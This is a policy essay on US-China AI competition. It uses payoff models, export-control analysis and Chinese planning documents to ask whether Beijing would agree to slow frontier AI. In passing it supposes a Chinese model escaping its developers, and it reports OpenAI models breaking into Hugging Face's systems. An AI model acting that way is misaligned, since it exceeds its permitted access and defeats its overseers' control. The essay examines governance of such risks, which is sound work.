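The case of He Jiankui is closer to AI safety because it concerned a dangerous use of a new technology. In November 2018 He, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Within days, the science ministry ordered him to stop work. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and in December a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. An amendment to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

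This time China gave up very little by showing restraint. There was no industry to close, scientists around the world had condemned the experiment, and many other countries already banned such births. Chinese researchers could still edit the genes of crops and adult patients, where the commercial value was. An equivalent rule for AI would ban one reckless use of a model without limiting its general capabilities, like the bans on particular dangerous uses at the bottom of Amodei's ladder. He Jiankui's case also suggests that such a rule might not be enforced in time. Chinese guidelines had prohibited implanting such embryos since 2003, but the authorities stepped in only after the girls had been born and the news was public.

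Neither case required Beijing to give up ground to a strategic rival. The same is true of the months in 2023 when Chinese companies delayed chatbots while the CAC finished its rules, because they could keep developing models. These precedents make domestic rules against specific AI dangers quite plausible, but they give little reason to expect Beijing to slow its frontier AI development unilaterally.

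### When restraint pays

The earlier payoff example can show what would have to be true for Beijing to hold back in a strategic race. Let the shared catastrophe cost China *c* points on average, instead of 2, whenever either country races. The payoffs to Beijing are then:

| | United States restrains itself | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains itself** | 3 | −*c* |
| **China races** | 4 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

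Let *p* be the chance, in Beijing's view, that the United States restrains itself. The expected payoffs are:

- for restraint, 3*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which equals 3*p* − *c* + *pc*
- for racing, (4 − *c*)*p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*), which equals 3*p* + 1 − *c*

The payoff for restraint minus the payoff for racing is *pc* − 1, so Beijing does better to restrain itself when *pc* exceeds 1. Restraint always means giving up the one point that Beijing could have gained by racing, but it avoids the loss of *c* only if the Americans also hold back, because otherwise the danger is there anyway.

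With *c* = 2, restraint is Beijing's better choice only if it thinks the Americans are more likely than not to hold back too, as before. With *c* = 4, a chance above one in four is enough, and with *c* = 10, a chance above one in ten. If *c* is 1 or less, restraint is never the better choice, even if Beijing trusts the Americans completely. And if Beijing is certain that they will race, it will race too, however much it fears the result. This is again the trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

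*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar trap among companies. In its model, once the market is large enough, firms race to AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. The paper therefore considers remedies such as commitment devices and limits on resources.

The argument about a control-minded Party adds a term to this calculation. Suppose that racing also creates a danger inside China that American restraint would not remove, such as a Chinese model that escapes its developers and disrupts the state. If this danger lowers Beijing's payoff by *k* points whenever China races, restraint is the better choice when *pc* + *k* exceeds 1. With *c* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, the chance of American restraint need only be above one in four. If *k* is greater than 1, Beijing should hold back whatever Washington does. People who expect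 China to slow down alone must believe something like this, but Chen's article does not support a *k* that high, because the dangers he describes come mostly from enemies who would have AI anyway.

If the critique of the race story is right and Chinese leaders see little value in reaching superintelligence first, they gain less by racing and need less trust to stop. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the gain is also small when the two countries are level. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner half a mile from the finish whose rival is still at the start should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. They also assume that each extra bit of lead is worth more than the last, so pulling slightly ahead of an equal rival brings little.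 Their argument conflicts with Anthropic's view that talks go best when America is far ahead.

Goldstein and Salib explain why both countries should want to cancel the race better than they explain why either should trust the other to do so. They recognise that each would worry about the other working in secret, and propose a joint US-Chinese laboratory that would stay ahead of all others. Such a laboratory would require far more trust than most of the agreements Amodei has in mind.

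The case therefore has to establish both that Beijing believes in the danger and that it trusts the United States, since neither can fully replace the other. American conduct affects both. Transformer reports that when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it shows how American statements could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to favour restraint. Rendall and colleagues suggest that Washington could instead share methods for keeping AI under control, which would take little effort and would not require Beijing to promise anything in return. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union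 information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident either.

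## The case that Beijing would cooperate only on certain terms

The United States can share safety methods with China without a deal, but a mutual slowdown needs Beijing's agreement. Some observers think Beijing would agree on the right terms. They doubt that fear of AI alone will restrain Chinese leaders who badly want to catch up, but they think Washington can change what those leaders would gain or lose by signing. They disagree mostly about whether to begin with a threat or with modest talks on dangers both governments already recognise.

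### The second-place problem

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If both countries slow down equally, the one that was ahead stays ahead. Amodei says a speed limit on self-improvement "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). That is reassuring to a country that is ahead, but a country trying to overtake may see the same limit as a way of keeping it behind.

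In Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that American companies want everyone else to slow down because they are finding it harder to stay ahead. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in Beijing in which the columnist mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. The Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The comparison puts China in the place of a country that no longer exists, though Americans often cite Cold War arms control as proof that rivals can cooperate.

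In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader and a laggard can have different incentives to keep to a pause. If the leader raced alone, its chance of a safe victory would fall from 88 to about 82 per cent, because the added risk of catastrophe outweighs the gain in speed. The leader would therefore keep to the pause even if it thought a catastrophe was no worse than losing. A laggard that raced alone would raise its chance of a safe victory from 12 to about 32 per cent.

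Some experimental evidence also suggests that falling behind pushes players to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the unsafe move has the higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does. Mutual caution has the higher payoff overall only if the risk that builds up from unsafe moves can exceed about 13 per cent. This is only weak evidence about Beijing, because a government has far more to consider than a player in a game.

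The earlier payoff example can include the second-place problem. It gave Beijing 3 points for mutual restraint. Suppose that a pause is worth only 2 to the trailing side, and leave the other payoffs unchanged. As before, *p* is the chance, in Beijing's view, that the United States restrains itself, and *c* is the average cost to China of a shared catastrophe if either country races. The expected payoffs are:

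- for restraint, 2*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- for racing, 3*p* + 1 − *c*

The payoff for restraint minus the payoff for racing is *p*(*c* − 1) − 1, so restraint pays when *p*(*c* − 1) exceeds 1. Restraint cannot pay at *c* = 2, because *p* would have to be greater than 1. The table shows why, and what happens if racing carries a penalty of 0.5.

| | United States restrains itself | United States races |
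|---|---|---|
| **China restrains itself** | 2 | −2 |
| **China races, no penalty** | 2 | −1 |
| **China races, penalty of 0.5** | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Without a penalty, racing gives Beijing as many points as restraint if Washington holds back and one more if it does not, so even complete trust in Washington would only make Beijing indifferent between the two. With the penalty, restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 0.5, the same threshold as when mutual restraint was worth 3.

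These numbers are illustrative, and the second-place problem matters less as fear increases. At *c* = 4, without a penalty, it raises the chance of American restraint that Beijing requires only from one in four to one in three. At *c* = 10, the required chance rises from one in ten to one in nine. The problem is therefore a decisive objection mainly if Chinese leaders think the danger is moderate, which is roughly what Chan believes they think.

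Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, is more optimistic about a mutual pause. In Gan's model, a pause preserves each country's share of strategic control, and both gain from lower risks and development costs. But Beijing may object to preserving those shares. Even under Gan's assumptions, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so neither country would want to be the only one to stop.

### Trading throttling for pacing

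Goldstein and Salib conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", refers to a deal in which China accepts limits on its AI development, and the United States also slows its own developers and gives up the throttling. China would have little reason to accept a deal that kept it behind if it could otherwise catch up freely. The threat is meant to make Beijing expect to fall further behind if it refuses, which might make a mutual slowdown the better option.

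Compute is the obvious thing to restrict, because Chinese developers still depend heavily on American chips. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Washington could have increased the pressure in September by cracking down on chip smuggling through Southeast Asia, sanctioning Chinese companies for systematic distillation, or limiting their use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that the computing they rent in foreign data centres supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute.

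In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule that uses part of this power. It caps the compute that Chinese firms can rent abroad and requires licences for AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also closes loopholes that let Chinese companies have chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's and Samsung's. According to the ChinaTalk discussion, Chinese firms might respond by renting chips inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. Washington could threaten to close that loophole too, or offer to relax the rule as part of a deal.

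In the payoff example, the penalty works only because it depends on what China does. If Washington kept the same restrictions whether or not China raced, they would lower Beijing's payoffs from racing and restraint by the same amount, and at *c* = 2 restraint would again never be the better choice. Export controls may still slow China down, but Beijing has no reason to accept limits if the controls will stay anyway. Amodei wants to keep the controls during talks, so his plan would create this kind of incentive only if Washington were willing to relax some of them after a deal or hold further ones in reserve.

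Throttling could also reduce China's chance of winning the race if it broke an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, values keeping an agreement at 1 and losing the race at 0. It multiplies the value of winning by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the chance that the first country to break the agreement wins. The agreement is stable if the result is less than 1. If winning is worth 2 and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a country will keep the agreement as long as breaking it first would give it less than a 62.5 per cent chance of winning.

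That calculation assumes that both sides value the agreement equally. If being in second place reduced the agreement's value to 0.6 for China, Beijing would keep to it only if its chance of winning by cheating were below 37.5 per cent. A country that is behind and short of chips may well have a chance that low. China's weaker position therefore reduces its temptation to cheat as well as the deal's appeal.

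### Starting with smaller agreements

Chan would begin with each government acknowledging how the other sees the risks, and leave a global slowdown for later. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less compute and progress more slowly, so they think it will be a long time before it could escape human control. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. For them, accepting an American request to slow down would mean giving up growth now to prevent something they do not expect soon.

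Chinese officials do worry about hacking. When many Chinese users downloaded OpenClaw, an AI agent that automates computer tasks, they quickly warned that such tools could expose data and create security holes. Later, an American security company used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly compromise accounts on WeChat, the messaging service with 1.4 billion monthly users. Chan thinks the two governments could work together against threats from third parties, such as terrorists who want to create viruses, and against systems that accidentally get out of control.

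Under Chan's approach, neither government would have to give up any capability, so the second-place problem would not arise. In the payoff example, it might raise Beijing's estimate of the danger, and perhaps its trust in Washington, with no penalty. But it might take years, and Chan does not explain how shared concern about terrorists would lead to a limit on the most capable models.

*US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the China newsletter writer Bill Bishop drafted with an AI model, suggests a permanent forum for this kind of cooperation. Bessent and He Lifeng would lead quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland. Working groups would deal with dangers that neither country can fully prevent alone, including AI in nuclear command, biological catastrophes and financial instability. Neither side would have to compromise its legitimate security, economic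 or technological interests, which makes the forum easier to accept but rules out most forms of pacing.

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, sees the growing restrictions on AI models themselves as a reason for the two governments to talk. Each government fears attacks that use the other country's models and is moving towards banning them. Bans would cut off models that many people now use. By one estimate that MacCarthy cites, Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. In China, researchers and company experts use American models through foreign proxies. Talks could help both governments avoid these bans, though keeping the other side's models available is a much smaller benefit than winning the AI race.

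Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further, and wants officials to discuss slowing down explicitly. The center, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, published the report on 10 September, before planned talks between the two governments. It proposed five deliverables:

1. an "AI red phone" for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time
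2. an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require steps to slow development in future
3. a regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
4. a joint declaration that both sides should publish their latest research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, and on keeping models under control
5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi about loss of control, with a commitment to discuss pacing

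The center thinks the two governments need a shared understanding of the danger, but not mutual trust. It suspects Beijing believes it can manage its own developers and most fears that an American company will rush out an uncontrollable model. If so, Beijing would have a selfish reason to ask how Washington intends to prevent that. The report recommends opening with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and giving Chinese officials time to ask questions.

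The definition, the working group and the joint statement all concern pacing, but none would limit anyone's models. The call for a definition comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. Many observers read the post as setting out Beijing's conditions for the talks. Agreeing on that distinction could be a real first step, but it could also give Beijing grounds to reject any limit on general capabilities as disguised economic competition. The center admits that either side could always find a reason to reject a definition. It wants the United States to publish some safety research even if China publishes none, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too.

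### Does pressure persuade?

The main objection to throttling is that it may confirm Beijing's suspicion that Washington is trying to contain China. The Global Times article presents American calls for a slowdown and American refusals to slow down as two versions of that effort. In the NDTV article, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai says that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and blacklists. Jiang adds that dialogue on sensitive technology first requires mutual political trust.

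The payoff example shows how a threatened penalty could fail by reducing Beijing's trust in American restraint. At *c* = 2, with mutual restraint worth 2, Beijing restrains itself only if the penalty plus *p*, its estimate of the chance that the Americans will hold back, is more than 1. A penalty of 0.5 is enough if *p* is 0.6. If the threat itself lowers *p* to 0.4, the same penalty fails, and Washington would need one above 0.6. More pressure helps only if it raises the penalty by more than it lowers *p*.

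People who favour pressure can reply that China's terms would require Washington to give up its bargaining power before talks begin, and that a threat with a clear way to avoid it is different from containment. However, American officials have seldom offered China such a way. The controls that began in 2022 were not part of a proposal for a mutual slowdown. On 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress, Bessent dismissed a pause "because the Chinese won't pause." This gives Chinese officials little reason to think that accepting limits on their own AI would lead to limits on American AI.

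CCTV's other condition was that the United States first show that its rules apply equally to American companies. The center considers this condition mostly met. In 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to limit the release of another. The government exempted Chinese open-weight models from the same voluntary framework, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do. But the framework is secret, so Beijing cannot check how strictly Washington applies it.

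*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) emphasizes reassurance. It argues that American restraint would not be an undue concession to rivals, because its purpose is to benefit the United States, for which a preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging. Reassurance and pressure can work together if Washington makes clear how it would respond to specific Chinese actions. They are harder to combine if the officials applying pressure also say that they will never slow down.

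### Rare earths and the credibility of a threat

China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for missiles, drones and many other high-tech products. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes how China answered American chip controls with its own export restrictions on critical minerals. According to NDTV, Xi has since used rare earths to make Trump retreat from tariffs of more than 100 per cent and to block a rule that would have extended American sanctions to many more Chinese companies. In a 2025 truce, China guaranteed supplies of rare earths in return for lower tariffs. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components, so retaliation could directly slow the American AI boom.

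Fear of retaliation has affected American policy. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, because it did not want to upset the truce. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit in September 2026, the American side excluded export controls related to national security from trade talks. This kept the controls in place, but Washington did not use them to bargain.

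A threat has less effect if Beijing doubts that Washington will carry it out. If Beijing sees only an even chance of suffering the 0.5 penalty, the expected penalty is 0.25. At *c* = 2, Beijing will then hold back only if the chance of American restraint is above 75 per cent. American officials who have already backed down over rare earths would have to persuade Beijing that they would act differently over AI.

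The November rule serves so many purposes that Beijing can learn little from it about what it would have to do to get the rule lifted. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent had pushed for action for months and got it only hours before leaving with Trump for Asia. Bessent was due to meet He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct channel for emergencies. This is close to the mix of pressure and talks that supporters of leverage want, but nothing on that agenda would have traded relief from the rule for limits on Chinese AI. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* also describes the rule as an attempt to calm public anger over a scandal involving Nvidia without antagonising Beijing too much.

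China's ability to retaliate also gives supporters of pressure some encouragement. If each country can hurt the other, each can punish a broken agreement, and Beijing might feel safer signing a deal it could help enforce. But this ability to hurt each other also makes it dangerous for either side to start the confrontation that would lead to a deal.

### Would chips buy cooperation?

Washington could instead offer China more chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. A Brookings article that partly defends the decision quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying, "We are literally handing away our advantage." Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that by the end of May 2026 the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.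 The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the United States got little in return.

Gan's model suggests that a generous offer of chips could undermine the agreement it was meant to secure. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. The leader would then have much less time to respond to cheating, and deterring cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Once China had the chips, it would also have less to fear from later throttling.

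Supporters of chip sales reply that Washington could give up part of its lead without losing all of it. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the quality of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute. The Brookings article argues that controls must also account for other interests, such as keeping American companies dominant in world markets. Its title bases the case for looser controls on superintelligence not being imminent, whereas most supporters of urgent pacing believe that it is.

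It is unclear how much Beijing would concede in exchange for chips. A Lawfare article points out that after Washington approved limited H200 sales, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying them because it wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. Yet Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. Beijing, which would have to sign the agreement, may therefore value the chips less than Chinese companies do.

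American bargaining power over chips may also be temporary. A forecast in The Korea Times puts foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market at 21 per cent in 2026, down from 34 per cent a year earlier. The figure understates China's dependence on American chips because it excludes computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. But if China's own chips keep improving, American threats and offers will have less influence each year, which is a reason to seek a deal soon.

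Washington would also have to decide how much of its lead to give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes repeatedly hearing on a visit to the capital that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it can feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody could clearly say how far ahead would be enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that a slowdown by the United States alone would shrink its lead less than many people think. If so, Washington could offer Beijing more generous terms. But if it always wants a larger lead before it will negotiate, it cannot credibly offer Beijing anything other than second place.

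## What China's leaders say they want from AI and what the state spends on it

How much Beijing would give up by holding back its frontier models depends on what its leaders want from AI. One reading of Chinese policy is that they most want to build superhuman AI before the United States does, in which case a limit on capabilities would block their main goal. Another is that they mainly want factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, in which case they could accept some limits on the most capable models without giving up much. For example, the AI Futures Project's draft cap on research compute would still let companies use most of their compute to serve customers.

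### Industrial targets from 2017 to 2025

State Council plans are the best public evidence of what the leadership wants done, because ministries and provinces have to turn them into their own programmes. The plans also contain many goals that go unmet, and they would not mention a secret project.

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) contains goals for three dates:

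| Year | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The "world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

In the plan, the State Council calls AI a new focus of international competition, seeks a first-mover advantage for China and expects AI to strengthen national defence. It also admits that the country lacks major original results in basic theory and high-end chips. A country could meet every target in the table without building a system that outperforms people at most tasks. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, put the core industries of China's "smart economy"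 at 1 trillion yuan or more. If that category matches the plan's core AI industry, China met the 2030 target about four years early.

Xi has used competitive language with the Politburo too. In 2018 he urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he told the Politburo that China had to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (translated by Johnson (2025) in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*).

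The AI+ plan of August 2025, formally the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is mostly about putting AI to use, from crop breeding to elder care. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It also wants frontier advances, including new model architectures, more efficient training and progress on very large computing clusters, but the plan does not mention AGI, as Transformer noted. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told a conference panel that the plan was for diffusion and adoption, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*.

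Whether China is ahead of the United States in adopting AI is uncertain. In a July 2024 survey, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. But *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that such comparisons give conflicting results depending on the survey and its criteria.

### General AI in the new five-year plan

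China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. In it the government promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead the world in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In DigiChina's collection of specialists' comments, *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and points out military phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions". He thinks the plan has striking similarities to Trump's AI Action Plan, since both governments present AI as crucial to strategic competition and want it to advance faster.

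The drafters give general AI half a sentence. After encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies, they mention "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's English translation. The Chinese sentence, quoted in an online discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has the verb "explore" but no word for "actively".

Translators also disagree about the noun. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, a tool for many different tasks. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who contributed to the DigiChina collection, prefers "general-purpose". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) takes the phrase to mean AGI, and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*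 accepts that the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017, but argues that it no longer can, because the 2026 plan treats it separately from general-purpose large models. This argument is good because the plan takes up "general-purpose large language models" in the next sentence. The drafters probably meant something beyond today's chatbots, though it could still fall well short of superhuman AI.

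Other parts of the plan suggest that Beijing's interest in general AI is long-term. None of its 20 main targets is for the capability of AI models. The closest are for research spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year and for the core digital industries to rise from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. Both are "anticipatory" targets, whereas those for grain, energy production and forest cover are binding. Costigan adds that the government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI.

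One contributor to the online discussion took the clause's brevity as a sign that the drafters did not understand how important AGI would be. If so, the plan shows what Beijing believed in early 2026 but is weak evidence of what it would want if its leaders came to share Silicon Valley's expectations about AGI.

### The argument over whether China is racing

Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, makes a detailed case for the race reading. He argues that AGI has moved from a distant research goal to an explicit aim of policy, and much of his evidence comes from local governments:

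- In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI, with the task of building agents that have core human cognitive abilities.
- In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool compute, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI".
- Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI. Winners of a related competition could get subsidies, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they set up their projects there.
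- In April 2025 Shanghai named several branches of AGI research, including embodied, scientific and brain-inspired intelligence.

Johnson also argues that Beijing can pursue both frontier AI and widespread adoption. In his view, adoption brings in money and makes the Party more popular, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. This is a fair objection to treating the emphasis on adoption as proof that the leaders do not care about AGI.

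However, some of Johnson's evidence depends on a generous reading of the word "general". In June 2025 MIIT, the industry ministry, held a meeting on "general large models" and models for particular industries, from which he concluded that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But "general large models" sound like ordinary general-purpose models, which ChinaTalk says the new five-year plan distinguishes from AGI. Shanghai's list also looks more like a broad research programme than an attempt to reach superintelligence first by training ever larger models. Local officials may simply have used the label "general AI" to attract companies.

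The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers remained unconvinced that AGI was imminent, and that top leaders had not made it a national priority or target. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The central government's documents fit this view better than they fit Johnson's, although the word "yet" leaves open that this could change.

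Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, and talk less about AGI than their American rivals. It names Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions. Wu has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson cites this as a sign of what the Party now believes, but Wu also has reason to impress investors and customers.

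The Party can help Wu pursue his goal without sharing it. The five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach in state-funded projects. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, says the state arranges subsidies and purchases so that following national priorities is the cheapest option, rather than telling companies which models to build. A government that works this way could end up in a race to AGI because its biggest companies wanted one, even if it never ordered one.

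The adoption reading also leaves reasons to doubt that Beijing would cooperate. Leaders who want economic growth and independence from American chips have good reasons to reject many limits, even if they never think about superintelligence. They would probably object most to caps on chips and to restrictions on open-weight models, which help Chinese technology spread abroad. They would have less to lose from a ban on systems that improve themselves without human control.

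### What the money pays for

A government's spending can show which aims it takes seriously, but the large Chinese figures are hard to interpret because most are announcements and few cover frontier models alone. The table compares some of them with the plans of four American companies.

| Source of money | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, third phase (May 2024) | 344 billion yuan | Registered capital, to invest over many years | Chips and chipmaking |
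| National AI fund (January 2025) | 60 billion yuan | Registered capital | AI companies and their suppliers |
| Bank of China (January 2025) | 1 trillion yuan over five years | Announced | Loans and other finance for the AI industry |
| Alibaba (February 2025) | 380 billion yuan over three years | Announced | Cloud computing and AI infrastructure |
| Chinese lenders (end of 2025) | 3.63 trillion yuan | Loans outstanding | Small and medium technology firms |
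| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (2026) | $650 billion in one year | Announced | AI |

Only the loans to small and medium firms have definitely been paid out. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society gives their total in the DigiChina collection, but it covers technology firms in general, and the borrowers must repay it. The Bank of China announcement cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* is a promise of finance to a whole industry. Some of the money is also counted twice, because Bank of China is an investor in the chip fund.

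Even the announced sums look small compared with American spending. Spread evenly over five years, Bank of China's trillion yuan comes to about $28 billion a year, or roughly 4 per cent of the $650 billion that Brookings reports for the four American companies in 2026. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies average more than $160 billion, about nine times as much. Wu has since said that Alibaba will spend more than it first announced, but it would have to spend several times more to close the gap.

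None of these figures measures spending on training frontier models alone. American companies and Alibaba spend much of their money on data centres that also serve customers. The chip fund pays for factories and equipment, which China would want under either interpretation of its aims. They would let it both train bigger models and run more of the AI that the State Council wants in shops and hospitals, without depending on American suppliers.

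Local and indirect support mostly favours Chinese hardware. Sun reports that energy subsidies have cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when government agencies compare bids. Provinces and cities have added their own incentives. This support is easy to underestimate because it can steer companies towards national goals without appearing in any AI budget.

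The government's plans for computing power mostly aim to use it better. In the five-year plan it promises more national computing hubs, public purchases of computing services, and nationwide monitoring to direct work to data centres with spare capacity. It also wants more organisations to move to public cloud services. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that cloud use is about 28 per cent in China, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that run their own data centres, which spreads scarce AI chips across many small, less efficient sites. She sees the push for efficiency as a response to American chip controls. The state can do little more to speed up the engineering of advanced chips, but it can make better use of existing ones.

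The plan also provides for "feasibility studies" of ultra-large computing clusters, which developers could use to train frontier models. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would probably be past that stage. The public programme does not look like a crash effort, though a secret project is possible and companies can build their own clusters.

Low spending is still weak evidence of low ambition. A country that cannot get enough advanced chips will spend less on training than it would like. Chinese companies also say that they need less money. Yutong Zhang of Moonshot said on the panel described by Digital Watch that they get comparable performance with 1 per cent of the resources of frontier laboratories. Developers have good reason to advertise their efficiency, but even a much smaller saving would make spending a misleading measure of effort. The spending figures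 are therefore evidence against an all-out state race, but they do not show what Beijing would do with more chips.

### Xi and Li on losing control

In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that the world should not ignore the growing risks of "losing control of technology". He warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

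Xi went further on 17 July, opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger in January, but at a Politburo session about future technologies in general.

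No one in China has more authority than Xi, so officials and companies will study these words closely. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that he gave the risks a prominent place. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. She argues that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and have become more attentive as those models approach the frontier. If she is right, Beijing may worry more about its own systems as they improve, which Singer also expects.

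Xi's meaning is uncertain. Arcesati points out that Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", and that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control broadly enough to include preserving people's judgement and power. Arcesati finds it unclear whether the leaders share AI safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and secondary risks of AI hints that he might, since a flaw in a model's design would be an inherent risk.

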